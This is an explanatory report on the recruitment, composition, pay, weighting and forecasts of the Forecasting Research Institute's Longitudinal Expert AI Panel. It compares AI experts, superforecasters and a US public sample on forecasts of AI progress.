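# Who sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and how they were recruited

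## What the panel is and who has taken part

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey in which the same people forecast, roughly once a month, how artificial intelligence will progress and affect work, science and society. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, launched the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. The experts on the panel are computer scientists, employees of AI companies, economists and AI policy researchers. FRI also puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments (mostly about geopolitics), and to a sample of US adults not chosen for any expertise.

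*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how FRI built the panel and what its members forecast in the first three survey rounds, which FRI calls waves. Eleven of the paper's 23 authors work at FRI, and most of the others hold university posts. The corresponding author is Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Craig Falls, a private donor, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, supported the research. Open Philanthropy's support includes a two-year grant of $1,071,000 to create the panel. It lists the grant under its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

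### Purpose and schedule

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wants the panel to consist of people whose opinions already reach governments. Murphy and colleagues define their target as "prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult" about AI. They argue that officials rely on experts anyway when a technology is new and its course uncertain, and that public debate about AI is based largely on anecdote and speculation. Regular numerical forecasts from these experts would give officials something firmer to use. Philip Tetlock, FRI's chief scientist and a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, has described the aim similarly. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an essay in which he contrasts precise, policy-relevant predictions with overconfident proclamations.

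LEAP chose its experts for their prominence. They come from more professions than the experts in earlier AI surveys, which mostly invited people who had published at leading machine-learning and computer science conferences. But the panel presumably has more professors and think-tank researchers than a random sample of people who work on AI would. The people whom governments consult are also not necessarily good at forecasting. In the fourth wave, late in 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached that score by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results.

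The survey's format makes such a miss visible. Each wave has five or six questions, and nearly every question comes with resolution criteria, which specify in advance what data will settle it. For instance, the question about how many US work hours generative AI assists will be settled by a later edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, or by a similar study. Other questions cover investment, electricity use, benchmark scores, drug discovery and the use of AI for companionship. Depending on the question, respondents give a probability, a single best estimate, or a median with 25th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their reasoning in writing. Because the same people take part repeatedly, FRI can compare each person's forecasts with their earlier ones.

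When outside data cannot settle a question, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks respondents to predict what LEAP panellists will think later. Such questions could resolve differently if sceptics left the panel and enthusiasts stayed, even with no change in AI. In the first wave, respondents estimated what share of panellists will say, at the end of 2030, that a slow, a moderate or a rapid scenario best matches the progress of AI. In the eighth wave, they gave the probability that more than half of panellists will agree, at some point before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 80%.

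FRI planned twelve waves in a typical year and has run somewhat fewer. It finished three before it released the working paper on 10 November 2025. The ninth, on catastrophic risks, closed on 10 June 2026, about a year after the launch, according to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A tenth followed on the benefits of AI, which FRI covers in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. FRI intends to repeat some questions every year. It first did so in the eighth wave, when it asked again how large AI's impact on human society will be by 2040.

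### The people behind the headline count

Murphy and colleagues report these numbers for the first three waves:

| Group | Respondents | Share of all experts |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 22% |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 22% |
| Economists | 68 | 20% |
| AI policy experts | 119 | 35% |
| **All experts** | **339** | |
| Superforecasters | 60 | |
| Members of the US public | 1,400 | |

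The figure of 339 counts every expert who completed at least one of the three waves, including anyone who answered in June and never returned. A single wave can have considerably fewer respondents. *Wave 2* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), summarises answers from 277 experts. FRI sorts people by the job they report when they enrol, so a scientist whom it found through academic papers but who now works at an AI company appears under industry.

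Of the 76 computer scientists, 41 are professors, 30 of them at institutions ranked in the top 20 for the subject. Ten of the 76 are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI, and the median computer scientist on the panel has 7,100 citations. Citation totals favour people with long careers, but FRI also looked for younger researchers. Twenty-three of the computer scientists wrote papers that reviewers rated among the best at NeurIPS or ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences, and eight others are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers with unusually high citation counts for their stage.

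Of the 76 members of the industry group, 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 work for other companies that train the largest models, helped to build a leading language model, or work for one of the 30 AI-related companies that have raised the most money. The other 35 came in by other routes, such as a recommendation or a publication record from before they moved into a company. The industry group's median of 9,100 citations is higher than the computer scientists', but Murphy and colleagues had citation data for only 59% of the industry group, against 95% of the computer scientists. The median describes the industry members who publish, and many engineers at AI companies publish little.

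So employees of those five companies make up about 6% of the 339 experts. One of the paper's main findings is that the median expert expects much slower progress than the leaders of the frontier companies do. Murphy and colleagues also found that the four expert groups differ little in their forecasts. This is weak evidence that employees of the five companies agree with the panel rather than with their chief executives, because roughly three in four members of the industry group work elsewhere.

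The economists are the most academic group. Fifty-four of the 68 are professors, and 30 are at institutions with a top-50 economics department. Among the 96% with citation data, the median is 2,200 citations. Machine learning papers are cited far faster than economics papers, so this median does not imply that the economists have lower standing than the computer scientists.

The policy group is the largest, and its members are researchers and not officials: the report on the second wave describes the 97 who took part in it as research staff at policy think tanks. Seventy-five of the 119 work for 17 organisations that Murphy and colleagues list by name. (They give this as 60%; it is 63%.) The list runs across most of the American debate about AI and some way beyond it:

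- RAND, Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment are large, general-purpose research institutions.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security come at AI from national security.
- AI Now and the Data & Society Research Institute concentrate on the power of technology companies and on harms that AI already causes.
- The Future of Life Institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, while GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Law & AI work on how to govern the most advanced systems.
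- The Abundance Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation are friendlier to rapid development and warier of regulation.

The remaining organisations on the list are the Federation of American Scientists, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, the Centre for International Governance Innovation and Epoch AI. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI trends, both has people on the panel and runs FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark used in LEAP's forecasting questions. Murphy and colleagues list the organisations in no particular order and don't say how many panelists come from each, so it is unclear whether AI Now, for example, has more people on the panel than the Abundance Institute. They also report no median citation count for this group.

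### Names

Of the 173 people on TIME magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, twelve have answered at least one wave of LEAP. Murphy and colleagues divide the twelve among the four expert groups but do not name them.

The working paper does not name the rest of the panel either. It quotes at length from the experts' written reasoning, but identifies a respondent only by details such as a mention of being a mathematician. FRI is looking for "privacy-preserving" ways to publish more of this material. The academic co-authors include well-known AI researchers, among them Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich, but the paper does not identify any of them as a respondent.

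Anonymity may well make it easier for employees of AI companies to give frank forecasts, but it also means that outsiders have to rely on FRI's word that the panelists are distinguished. They can learn that ten of the most-cited authors in AI take part, but not whether those ten are mostly optimists or doubters about AI.

### Pay, time and prizes

FRI pays all three kinds of participant, at very different rates.

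| Participants | Pay for a full year | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $2,000 | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | $1,000 | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| Members of the public | no annual rate | $8 | 29 minutes |

An expert who takes the median time on a survey earns about $227 an hour, and a superforecaster who does so earns about $56. Superforecasters still spend twice as long on each survey, and 47% of their explanations are longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. The true times are probably longer for everyone, because the survey software stops timing when a respondent leaves the page, even to look something up. For comparison, the Pew Research Center designs the surveys for its large US opinion panel to take ten to fifteen minutes.

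At the second wave's turnout, these payments come to roughly $59,000 per survey, so two years of monthly surveys would cost more in participation fees alone than Open Philanthropy's entire $1,071,000 grant.

Murphy and colleagues removed people who seemed to be answering for the money. They dropped two experts and 35 members of the public for averaging under 15 minutes a survey and also writing fewer than ten words per explanation. They did not drop anyone for speed alone, because several panel members finish early by skipping questions on which they hold inside information.

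On top of the flat fee, FRI offers prizes for accurate forecasts and for good written reasoning. It scores accuracy with proper scoring rules, under which people get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For yes-or-no questions it uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. If someone believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Human judges and language models grade the written reasoning in each wave, using criteria that FRI keeps private so that forecasters can't tailor their answers to them.

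The paper acknowledges a gap in the guarantee of honesty, which holds when the reward rises in proportion to the score. A large prize for the few best forecasters can instead tempt people to give extreme answers, because a bold forecast that happens to come true beats many sensible ones. The earliest LEAP questions resolved at the end of 2025, but many of the most consequential concern 2030 or 2040, so an accuracy prize for those is years away. FRI hopes that skill on the near questions will show whom to trust on the distant ones, but an earlier FRI study that compared short-term accuracy with long-term beliefs about AI and other risks found no correlation between the two.

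## How the experts were chosen

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest earlier surveys of conference authors. In autumn 2023, it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. About 15% of those contacted took part.

The advantage of this approach is that a single rule determines who is invited, and anyone can look up the authors. But it reaches only one profession. For the previous edition, in 2022, the survey's organisers contacted only authors from NeurIPS and ICML. Adding four venues roughly quadrupled the number of participants, and Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect on opinions. They also caution that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence AI's course. Many of LEAP's questions involve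 such factors, including how many working hours AI will assist.

FRI recruited separately for each of LEAP's four expert groups. Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP as the first survey to comprehensively measure the beliefs of all four groups.

FRI used several sources for each group to assemble its sampling frame, the list of people who could receive an invitation. For example, no conference programme or membership roll covers AI policy experts. FRI usually invited everyone who met a criterion, but drew names at random where a source yielded too many, mainly in industry and policy. When it needed more respondents, it gathered more names. FRI later weights the answers to targets based only on the first round of names, called the initial frame.

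### Computer scientists

FRI began with OpenAlex, an open database of academic publications and citations. It took papers published since 2012 on about forty topics, dropped those with fewer than 30 citations, and added up each author's citations. The 200 authors with the highest totals went on the list.

To include younger researchers, FRI made a second list, of authors whose first publication was no more than twelve years old. For this list, it divided each paper's citations by the paper's age, so a two-year-old paper with 800 citations counts for more (400) than a ten-year-old paper with 3,000 (300). The top 100 authors on this measure brought the number of computer scientists from OpenAlex to 300. Among the 68% for whom FRI had data, the median was 137,732 citations. That is about nineteen times the median for the computer scientists on the panel, many of whom came from sources that favour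 younger researchers.

The topics are OpenAlex's own labels. They include reinforcement learning and natural language processing, but also solar radiation forecasting, earthquake warning and mineral prospecting. None is specifically about large language models or AI safety, so researchers in those areas had to qualify through related topics.

Even citations per year take time to build up. To find people earlier in their careers, FRI used the scores that reviewers give to papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR. Each reviewer rates the paper and also states how confident they are in the rating. FRI took these numbers from Paper Copilot, a website that collects them, and calculated a score for each accepted paper:

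score = Σ *r*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / *N*⁰·⁹

Here *r*ᵢ is a reviewer's rating, *c*ᵢ is that reviewer's confidence, and *N* is the number of reviews. Dividing by *N* would give a plain average, but the slightly smaller exponent gives papers with more reviews a small bonus. If four reviewers all give a rating of 8 with a confidence of 4, the sum is 128 and the score is about 36.8. With three such reviewers, the sum is 96 and the score is about 35.7, so the fourth review raises the score by only 3%.

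Confidence has a much larger effect. Four reviewers who give a 6 with a confidence of 5 produce a score of about 34.5, while four who give an 8 with a confidence of 3 produce about 27.6. A paper can therefore rank well above one that reviewers rated higher but with less confidence. This probably favours work in established areas, where reviewers feel sure of themselves, over unusual work.

FRI invited the first author of each top-scoring paper, or the next author if it could not find the first one's contact details. It took 40 people from the latest edition of each conference (NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025), 20 from the edition before, and 10 from each earlier one back to 2021, for a total of up to 170. It left out the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, which is slightly odd because researchers who publish there build the kind of test that many LEAP questions are about.

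In a later round, FRI extended its list of most-cited authors from 200 to 250 and its list of early- and mid-career authors from 100 to 200. It added 75 highly cited senior authors, defined as people who first published at least 13 years ago. It also took the eight top-ranked AI professors at each of the ten top-ranked institutions in CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments.

### Economists

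To find economists, FRI ran two searches of RePEc, a database of economics publications. Economics papers carry standard subject codes, known as JEL codes. The first search covered papers that had the code for technological change and its diffusion and contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords. FRI ranked the authors by citations per year and invited those in the top 300 whose contact details were public.

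The second search dropped the requirement to mention AI and added the codes for innovation management and for economic growth. FRI meant to take the top 50 authors but took 57 because of a clerical error.

Murphy and colleagues considered the combined pool of about 335 economists less selective than the pools for the other groups, so they kept only people who had at least 400 citations or belonged to a top-50 economics institution. This filter removed only about a dozen people, leaving 323. The institutions with the most economists in this pool include the OECD, the US Census Bureau and the Bank for International Settlements, which are all public bodies, but the economists who joined the panel are mostly professors.

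FRI also invited 60 current and former members of the US Economic Experts Panel, a group of prominent economists whom the Clark Center at the University of Chicago polls on policy questions. They come from all fields of economics and did not need to have written anything about AI.

Later, FRI added speakers and publicly listed attendees of events on the economics of AI, and applied the same citation-or-institution filter. Events qualified if they had taken place since 2022, in the United States or online, and had names combining a term such as "AI" or "automation" with one such as "labor market" or "growth". Staff then checked the events by hand. FRI searched the programmes of general economics conferences and the events of regional Federal Reserve Banks, seven think tanks and five AI companies.

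The resulting list has 44 entries, many of them single conference sessions. Eighteen are from regional Federal Reserve Banks, including eleven that involved the San Francisco Fed. Ten are listed under OpenAI. The other four AI companies have none, and of the seven think tanks, only the National Bureau of Economic Research has any. Economists who speak at or attend OpenAI's events may well take AI more seriously than the average economist.

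### Industry staff

FRI looked for industry experts in two places: companies that build leading AI models, and AI companies that have raised a lot of money.

FRI used two rankings to find the model builders. One, from Epoch AI's data, ranks models by the computation used to train them. The other, the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, ranks models by the votes of users who compare their answers. Together they gave 20 companies, with OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek at the top. FRI then looked up who had worked on each company's most recent models, and chose core contributors wherever a paper distinguished them from the rest.

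FRI wanted ten people from each of the top five companies and six from each of the next ten in both rankings, for a total of 220. The quotas did not account for company size. In a later round, FRI sought 25 more people from each of the top five companies and 15 more from each of the next ten, again for both rankings.

FRI chose the well-funded companies using Crunchbase, a database of company finances. It selected the 30 with the most funding among private AI-related companies that had raised at least $500 million in total and had raised money within the past two years. These included Databricks, Waymo and the defence company Anduril, which develop and use AI but don't train the largest language models. FRI then chose engineering and research staff at random, aiming for 25 people at each of the top ten companies and 15 at each of the other twenty. It later aimed for another 50 at each of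 the top ten and another 25 at each of the others.

This random draw fits poorly with FRI's aim of surveying prominent experts whom policymakers would consult. A junior engineer at Waymo was as likely to be invited as a senior one, if Crunchbase had contact details for both. But a random draw is less likely than a list of famous names to select people who speak for their companies in public. It may give a better picture of what ordinary technical staff, whom governments rarely consult, believe.

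### Policy researchers

FRI combined two lists of think tanks that work on AI policy, one from the Horizon Institute for Public Service and one from the 2020 Global Go To Think Tank Index. At general-purpose institutions such as Brookings, FRI considered only AI initiatives or staff with relevant expertise. It counted each AI initiative as a separate think tank, so an institution with two initiatives could receive twice as many invitations as an institution with one. This gave 62 think tanks or initiatives. FRI picked five researchers at random from each one's staff page, or fewer where it ran out of names.

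In the second round, Murphy and colleagues invited 20 more people from each institution with a response rate of 10% or less, and 10 more from each with a rate above 10% and up to 20%. A think tank that had initially received five invitations would get 20 more if nobody had accepted, 10 more if one person had, and none if two or more had.

The rule stops institutions whose researchers are most willing to join from dominating the group. It can't do much about differences in willingness within an institution. If only the researchers most interested in forecasting accept, more invitations will mostly bring in more people like them.

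FRI also invited research staff from Epoch AI, but left them out when it calculated its weighting targets.

### TIME's lists and personal recommendations

FRI also invited the 173 people on TIME's lists, some of whom it had already found by other means. It sorted the others into the four expert groups and excluded anyone who didn't fit any of them. Unlike most of the other sources, the lists are based on journalists' judgment of who is influential, which is arguably closer to what FRI wanted to measure than a citation count is.

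FRI also found experts by referral, or snowball sampling. It asked the people it had invited to recommend others, which added 172 invitees. Each person could name two people they expected to largely agree with, two they expected to largely disagree with, and any others they thought suitable.

The request for opponents is a sensible precaution, because people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. Its effect is limited because people can recommend only those they know or know of, and two researchers who disagree sharply about when AGI will arrive may still share assumptions, friends and funders. Murphy and colleagues do not report how many of the 172 people came from each part of the request.

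A person who came by referral also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- They met the requirements of another sampling category.
- They had more than 1,000 academic citations.
- They were a doctoral student or postgraduate researcher with more than 300 citations.

The conditions excluded only seven of the recommended people who enrolled. The rest averaged 11.6 years of experience, and 75% had a postgraduate degree. The citation thresholds are much easier for a machine-learning researcher to meet than for a policy analyst, who may write mostly reports and briefings. A policy analyst could still qualify through the first condition, for example by working at a listed think tank.

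### Moving between groups

FRI groups its results by the jobs people report when they enrol, regardless of how it found them. It keeps the original groups for the weighting targets because it doesn't have self-reported affiliations for people who never enrolled.

Murphy and colleagues give participant numbers under both systems:

| Group | By original source | By current affiliation |
|---|---|---|
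| Computer science | 61 | 76 |
| Economics | 66 | 68 |
| Industry | 57 | 76 |
| Policy | 96 | 119 |
| Total | 280 | 339 |

Every group grows and the total rises by 59, so moving people between groups cannot be the only reason for the differences. The paper does not explain the increase. People who were referred may account for much of it, since they had no original source.

Sorting people by employer makes sense for learning what people inside AI companies now think, but it also makes the groups less distinct. A professor who moved to an AI lab last year may still have mostly academic training and contacts. This could be one reason the four groups' forecasts are so similar.

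### Whom the lists miss

Most of the gaps that Murphy and colleagues acknowledge come from missing names and contact details. They wanted 220 people from the companies that build leading models but found 209, because some companies do not publicly credit enough contributors. They wanted 550 people from well-funded companies but found 370. The target was 25 people from each of the ten companies with the most funding and 15 from each of the next twenty, but Crunchbase had no contact details for three of the first group and seven of the second. Those ten companies, a third of those chosen, account for the whole shortfall of 180, and none of their employees could be reached through Crunchbase.

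The selection rules create other gaps. At the leading labs, FRI looked for people with public credit for a recent model. This favours those who train models over those who test them for dangers, sell them or deal with governments, and it misses people who joined after the latest release. The funding list covers only private companies, and it leaves out small start-ups and the hospitals, banks and manufacturers that buy AI systems. Many LEAP forecasts centre on how quickly such organisations adopt AI, but FRI did not set out to recruit the people who make those decisions.

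Economists outside the United States could qualify through the citation searches, but the Clark Center's panel is American, and the events took place in the United States or online. The searches also depended on subject codes, so they could miss an economist who studies AI and wages if the paper carried only labour-economics codes. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a separate study with several of the same researchers, avoided this problem by also searching the staff of the 100 top-ranked economics institutions for anyone who had written about the economics of AI.

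The policy frame consists almost entirely of think-tank researchers. Civil servants, legislative staff, trade unionists and law professors could join only by another route, such as a recommendation. The Global Go To index could not include organisations founded after 2020, so their researchers could enter the frame only through the Horizon Institute's list. The four groups also leave out specialists in several subjects that LEAP covers. The survey includes questions about drug discovery, electricity use and AI companionship, but FRI drew up no list of pharmacologists, energy analysts or psychologists.

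Almost everyone FRI looked for had already chosen to work on AI or technological change. People who expect AI to matter little have less reason to write papers about it, join an AI company or work on AI policy, so the lists may over-represent people who expect large effects. The economists from the Clark Center's panel are the main exception. If enough of them take part, FRI could compare their forecasts with those of the economists it found through their work on AI, and estimate roughly how much this selection affects the forecasts.

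## The superforecasters and the public sample

FRI also surveys superforecasters and a sample of the public, neither of whom it chose for any work on AI. By comparing the superforecasters with the experts, FRI can test general forecasting skill against knowledge of the field. Where the two groups disagree, the experts may know something that careful outsiders miss, or working on AI may have skewed their judgment. FRI can find out which as the questions resolve. The public sample shows where ordinary people and experts expect different futures, which matters to officials who take expert advice and are accountable to voters.

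### How someone becomes a superforecaster

Most superforecasters earned the title in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the early 2010s. Tetlock and his collaborators gave the title to the most accurate 2% of participants each year. The others earned it on Good Judgment Open, a website that hosts public forecasting tournaments, also mostly about geopolitics. Good Judgment Inc., the company that runs the site, certifies a small number of its most accurate users as superforecasters.

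A forecaster could reach the top 2% in a single year by luck, but people who do well by chance usually fall back towards the average the next time. Murphy and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others, who found that superforecasters kept up their performance over several years of geopolitical forecasting.

FRI invited all 67 superforecasters it found through Good Judgment Inc., and 60 took part. It does not reweight their answers, presumably because they are not meant to represent a wider population.

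In its June 2026 report on the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed "superforecasters" to "high-performing forecasters" in its usual one-sentence description of the panel. This looks like a change of wording only. FRI still calls the group superforecasters in the rest of that report and in its report on the ninth wave, and neither report mentions new members or a looser definition.

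### What a record in geopolitics shows about AI

People with such a record can weigh scattered evidence and put sensible probabilities on events, typically ones less than about a year away. The record is no evidence that they understand how AI systems work, and only weak evidence that they can forecast as far ahead as 2030 or 2040.

Some of the superforecasters' skill, such as reading rules closely, applies to any subject. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, explains how he approached a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve one, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027. Mayland read the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, and found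 that at least two years must pass after publication before it recognises a solution. A proof would therefore have had to appear by the end of 2025. He gave a probability of 2%, while the median expert gave 10%.

For the later dates in the same question, Mayland relied more on insiders. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be about a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge how far to trust him. If many superforecasters take their view of AI from people in the field, their agreement with the experts is weaker evidence that the experts are right than it seems.

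In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered several fields, so this is not a clean comparison of superforecasters with AI experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, including on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

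### How FRI recruited the public

FRI recruited its public sample through CloudResearch Connect, a platform that pays people to take part in research studies. It first invited about 2,600 people who had been highly engaged in earlier FRI projects that required a lot of effort over several weeks. Too few people with less education and older Republicans joined, so FRI ran two more rounds of recruitment.

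The first of these sought people over 50 who identified as Republicans. The second sought people who had one of these levels of education:

- no formal education
- some schooling, but no high school diploma
- a high school diploma or an equivalent, such as the GED
- some college, but no degree

Murphy and colleagues say in their main text that the second round covered people whose highest qualification is from high school. In practice, it also included people who had started college and left, but not those with a two-year associate's degree.

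FRI weights the answers of the resulting sample of 1,400 people to match the US population on age, gender, race and ethnicity, household income, education and party identification. The targets for party come from the Pew Research Center and the rest from census data. In the first three waves, weighting usually left the public's median forecast unchanged and never moved it by more than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

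Even after FRI weighted it to match the country on six characteristics, the public sample is not a random sample, in which every American adult would have a known chance of selection. People could join only if they were already on the platform, and most had also stuck with a demanding FRI project, so the sample favors diligent people with practice at forecasting. Weighting can correct the share of older Republicans, for example, but it cannot make people who enjoy weeks of forecasting exercises resemble those who would never sign up. Members probably also spend more time online than most Americans, and may have used AI more.

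### Checks on quality

FRI removed 35 members of the public and two experts for giving fast, low-effort answers. Its rule is lenient because anyone whose explanations averaged ten words or more stayed in, however quickly they finished. The rule would therefore not catch someone who pasted in a chatbot's answers.

Murphy and colleagues also checked whether poor effort or comprehension could explain the public's forecasts. They matched 832 members of the public to their answers in an earlier study, which had 24 questions about events less than six months away, such as how warm May 2025 would be in the contiguous United States and Meta's closing share price on 30 May. They split these people into two halves by accuracy on those questions, then compared the halves' LEAP forecasts.

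Confusion or inattention is probably not the main reason the public expects slower progress than the experts do. If it were, the less accurate half should have expected less progress than the more accurate half, but it did not do so consistently. The two halves were statistically indistinguishable on half of 68 forecasts, while the more accurate half expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. However, this comparison leaves out about 570 people with no matching record, and even the less accurate half had taken part in a previous forecasting study.

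Forecasters' past accuracy was only weakly related to what they expected from AI, with correlations ranging from −0.2 to 0.27. The less accurate forecasters tended to expect faster progress on driverless cars, drug discovery, electricity use and the Millennium Prize Problems. The more accurate ones tended to expect more investment in AI and more use of AI companions.

### How far the groups differ

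On the same 68 forecasts, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71%, more on 21%, and about the same on 9%. The 68 forecasts come from 14 questions, because most questions cover several dates and some also require several percentiles. Nine of the forecasts come from one question, about the share of sales of newly approved drugs that will come from drugs discovered with AI. The public expected a higher share than the experts did for 2027 (a median of 2.5%, compared with 1.6%), but a much lower share for 2040 (15%, compared with 25%).

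The typical gap between experts and the public is modest. Murphy and colleagues measure it with Cliff's δ, which compares every expert with every member of the public and takes the share of pairs in which the expert's forecast is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. Across the 68 forecasts, the figure is 16 percentage points toward faster progress. If no pairs were tied, the expert would expect faster progress in 58% of pairs and slower in 42%.

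Superforecasters were closer to the experts than the public was. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, predicted less progress in 26% and predicted more in 4%. The average gap was 9.8 points. But there are only 60 superforecasters, so a difference has to be larger for a statistical test to detect it. On one drug forecast for 2027, a gap of 14 points between experts and superforecasters was not significant, while on another a gap of 9 points between experts and the public was. Some of the apparent agreement between experts and superforecasters may therefore reflect the small size of the superforecaster group. Murphy and colleagues ran all these tests on unweighted answers, so the tests compare the people who took part, without the adjustments used for the published medians.

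The groups' forecasts differed widely on driverless ride-hailing. FRI estimated that driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. For 2030, the median expert forecast 20%, the median member of the public 12% and the median superforecaster 8%. The groups still overlapped considerably, with a quarter of the superforecasters giving 25% or more and a quarter of the experts giving 10% or less.

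Mayland's arithmetic helps explain why the medians were so far apart. He assumed that the share would double every year, from 0.27% to about 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. A single year without growth would halve the 2030 figure to 8.6%, close to the superforecasters' median, so the gap between 8% and 20% amounts to little more than one year's doubling. Mayland's 2.2% for 2027 was far below the median expert's 7.3%. He suspected that he gave more weight than the experts did to regulation and to the practical work of expanding city by city.

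On one headline question, the public's average answer for a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030 was 26%, compared with the experts' 23%. Respondents were predicting the panel's later verdict, so these figures are not probabilities that rapid progress will happen. FRI's original report described them that way, but FRI corrected its wording after the pseudonymous blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Titotal also argues that many respondents probably misread the long, complicated question. The three-point difference could easily come from how people understood it, rather than from the public being more bullish.

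### Whether the pattern has lasted

The public has remained the most cautious group on most of the questions that FRI has highlighted since. The superforecasters' position has changed more. In the fourth wave, late in 2025, they still tended to expect less progress than the experts where the two groups disagreed, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. By 2026, they expected about as much progress as the experts on some prominent questions and more on others.

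| Median forecast | Wave | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the largest data centres worldwide, end of 2030 | 4 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | 4 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 5 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 8 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
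| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 9 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

FRI chose these examples to publicise, so they cannot replace a count like the one across the 68 forecasts. The last row also concerns harm, and someone could expect rapid progress without expecting a disaster.

The repeated question about AI's impact on society by 2040 gives better evidence of a shift. Respondents spread their probabilities over a scale on which 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered in both the first and eighth waves, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between them. New recruits cannot explain these changes, because the comparison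 follows the same people. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so it fell further behind the experts'.

The public sample is also less hopeful about AI. In the eighth wave, 42% of its members expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

The superforecasters predicted when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI systems against a set of superforecasters' predictions from 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to FRI's description of the group as "bullish" on this question. Many of those who gave early dates thought the benchmark favoured AI, because it has many questions about weather, sport and finance, and because new systems get so many attempts that one may eventually pass by chance. Good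 Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the argument, but it takes these objections to the benchmark from the respondents' own explanations.

The superforecasters' early date has held up well so far. In July 2026, FRI announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Matching them doesn't settle when AI will beat them, but it makes the experts' forecast of 2030 and the public's of 2033 look late.

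## Who accepted, who stayed and how the answers are weighted

Most of the experts FRI tried to recruit did not take part. Murphy and colleagues give the size of each group's initial frame, its size after later rounds of invitations, and the number of people who completed at least one survey. Dividing the number of participants by the size of the full frame gives a rough response rate for each group.

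| Group | Initial frame | Full frame | Participants | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The rates are approximate because these counts leave out 59 of the 339 experts. If all 59 came from the full frame, the overall rate would be 8.4%. People who enrolled but never finished a survey count as non-respondents.

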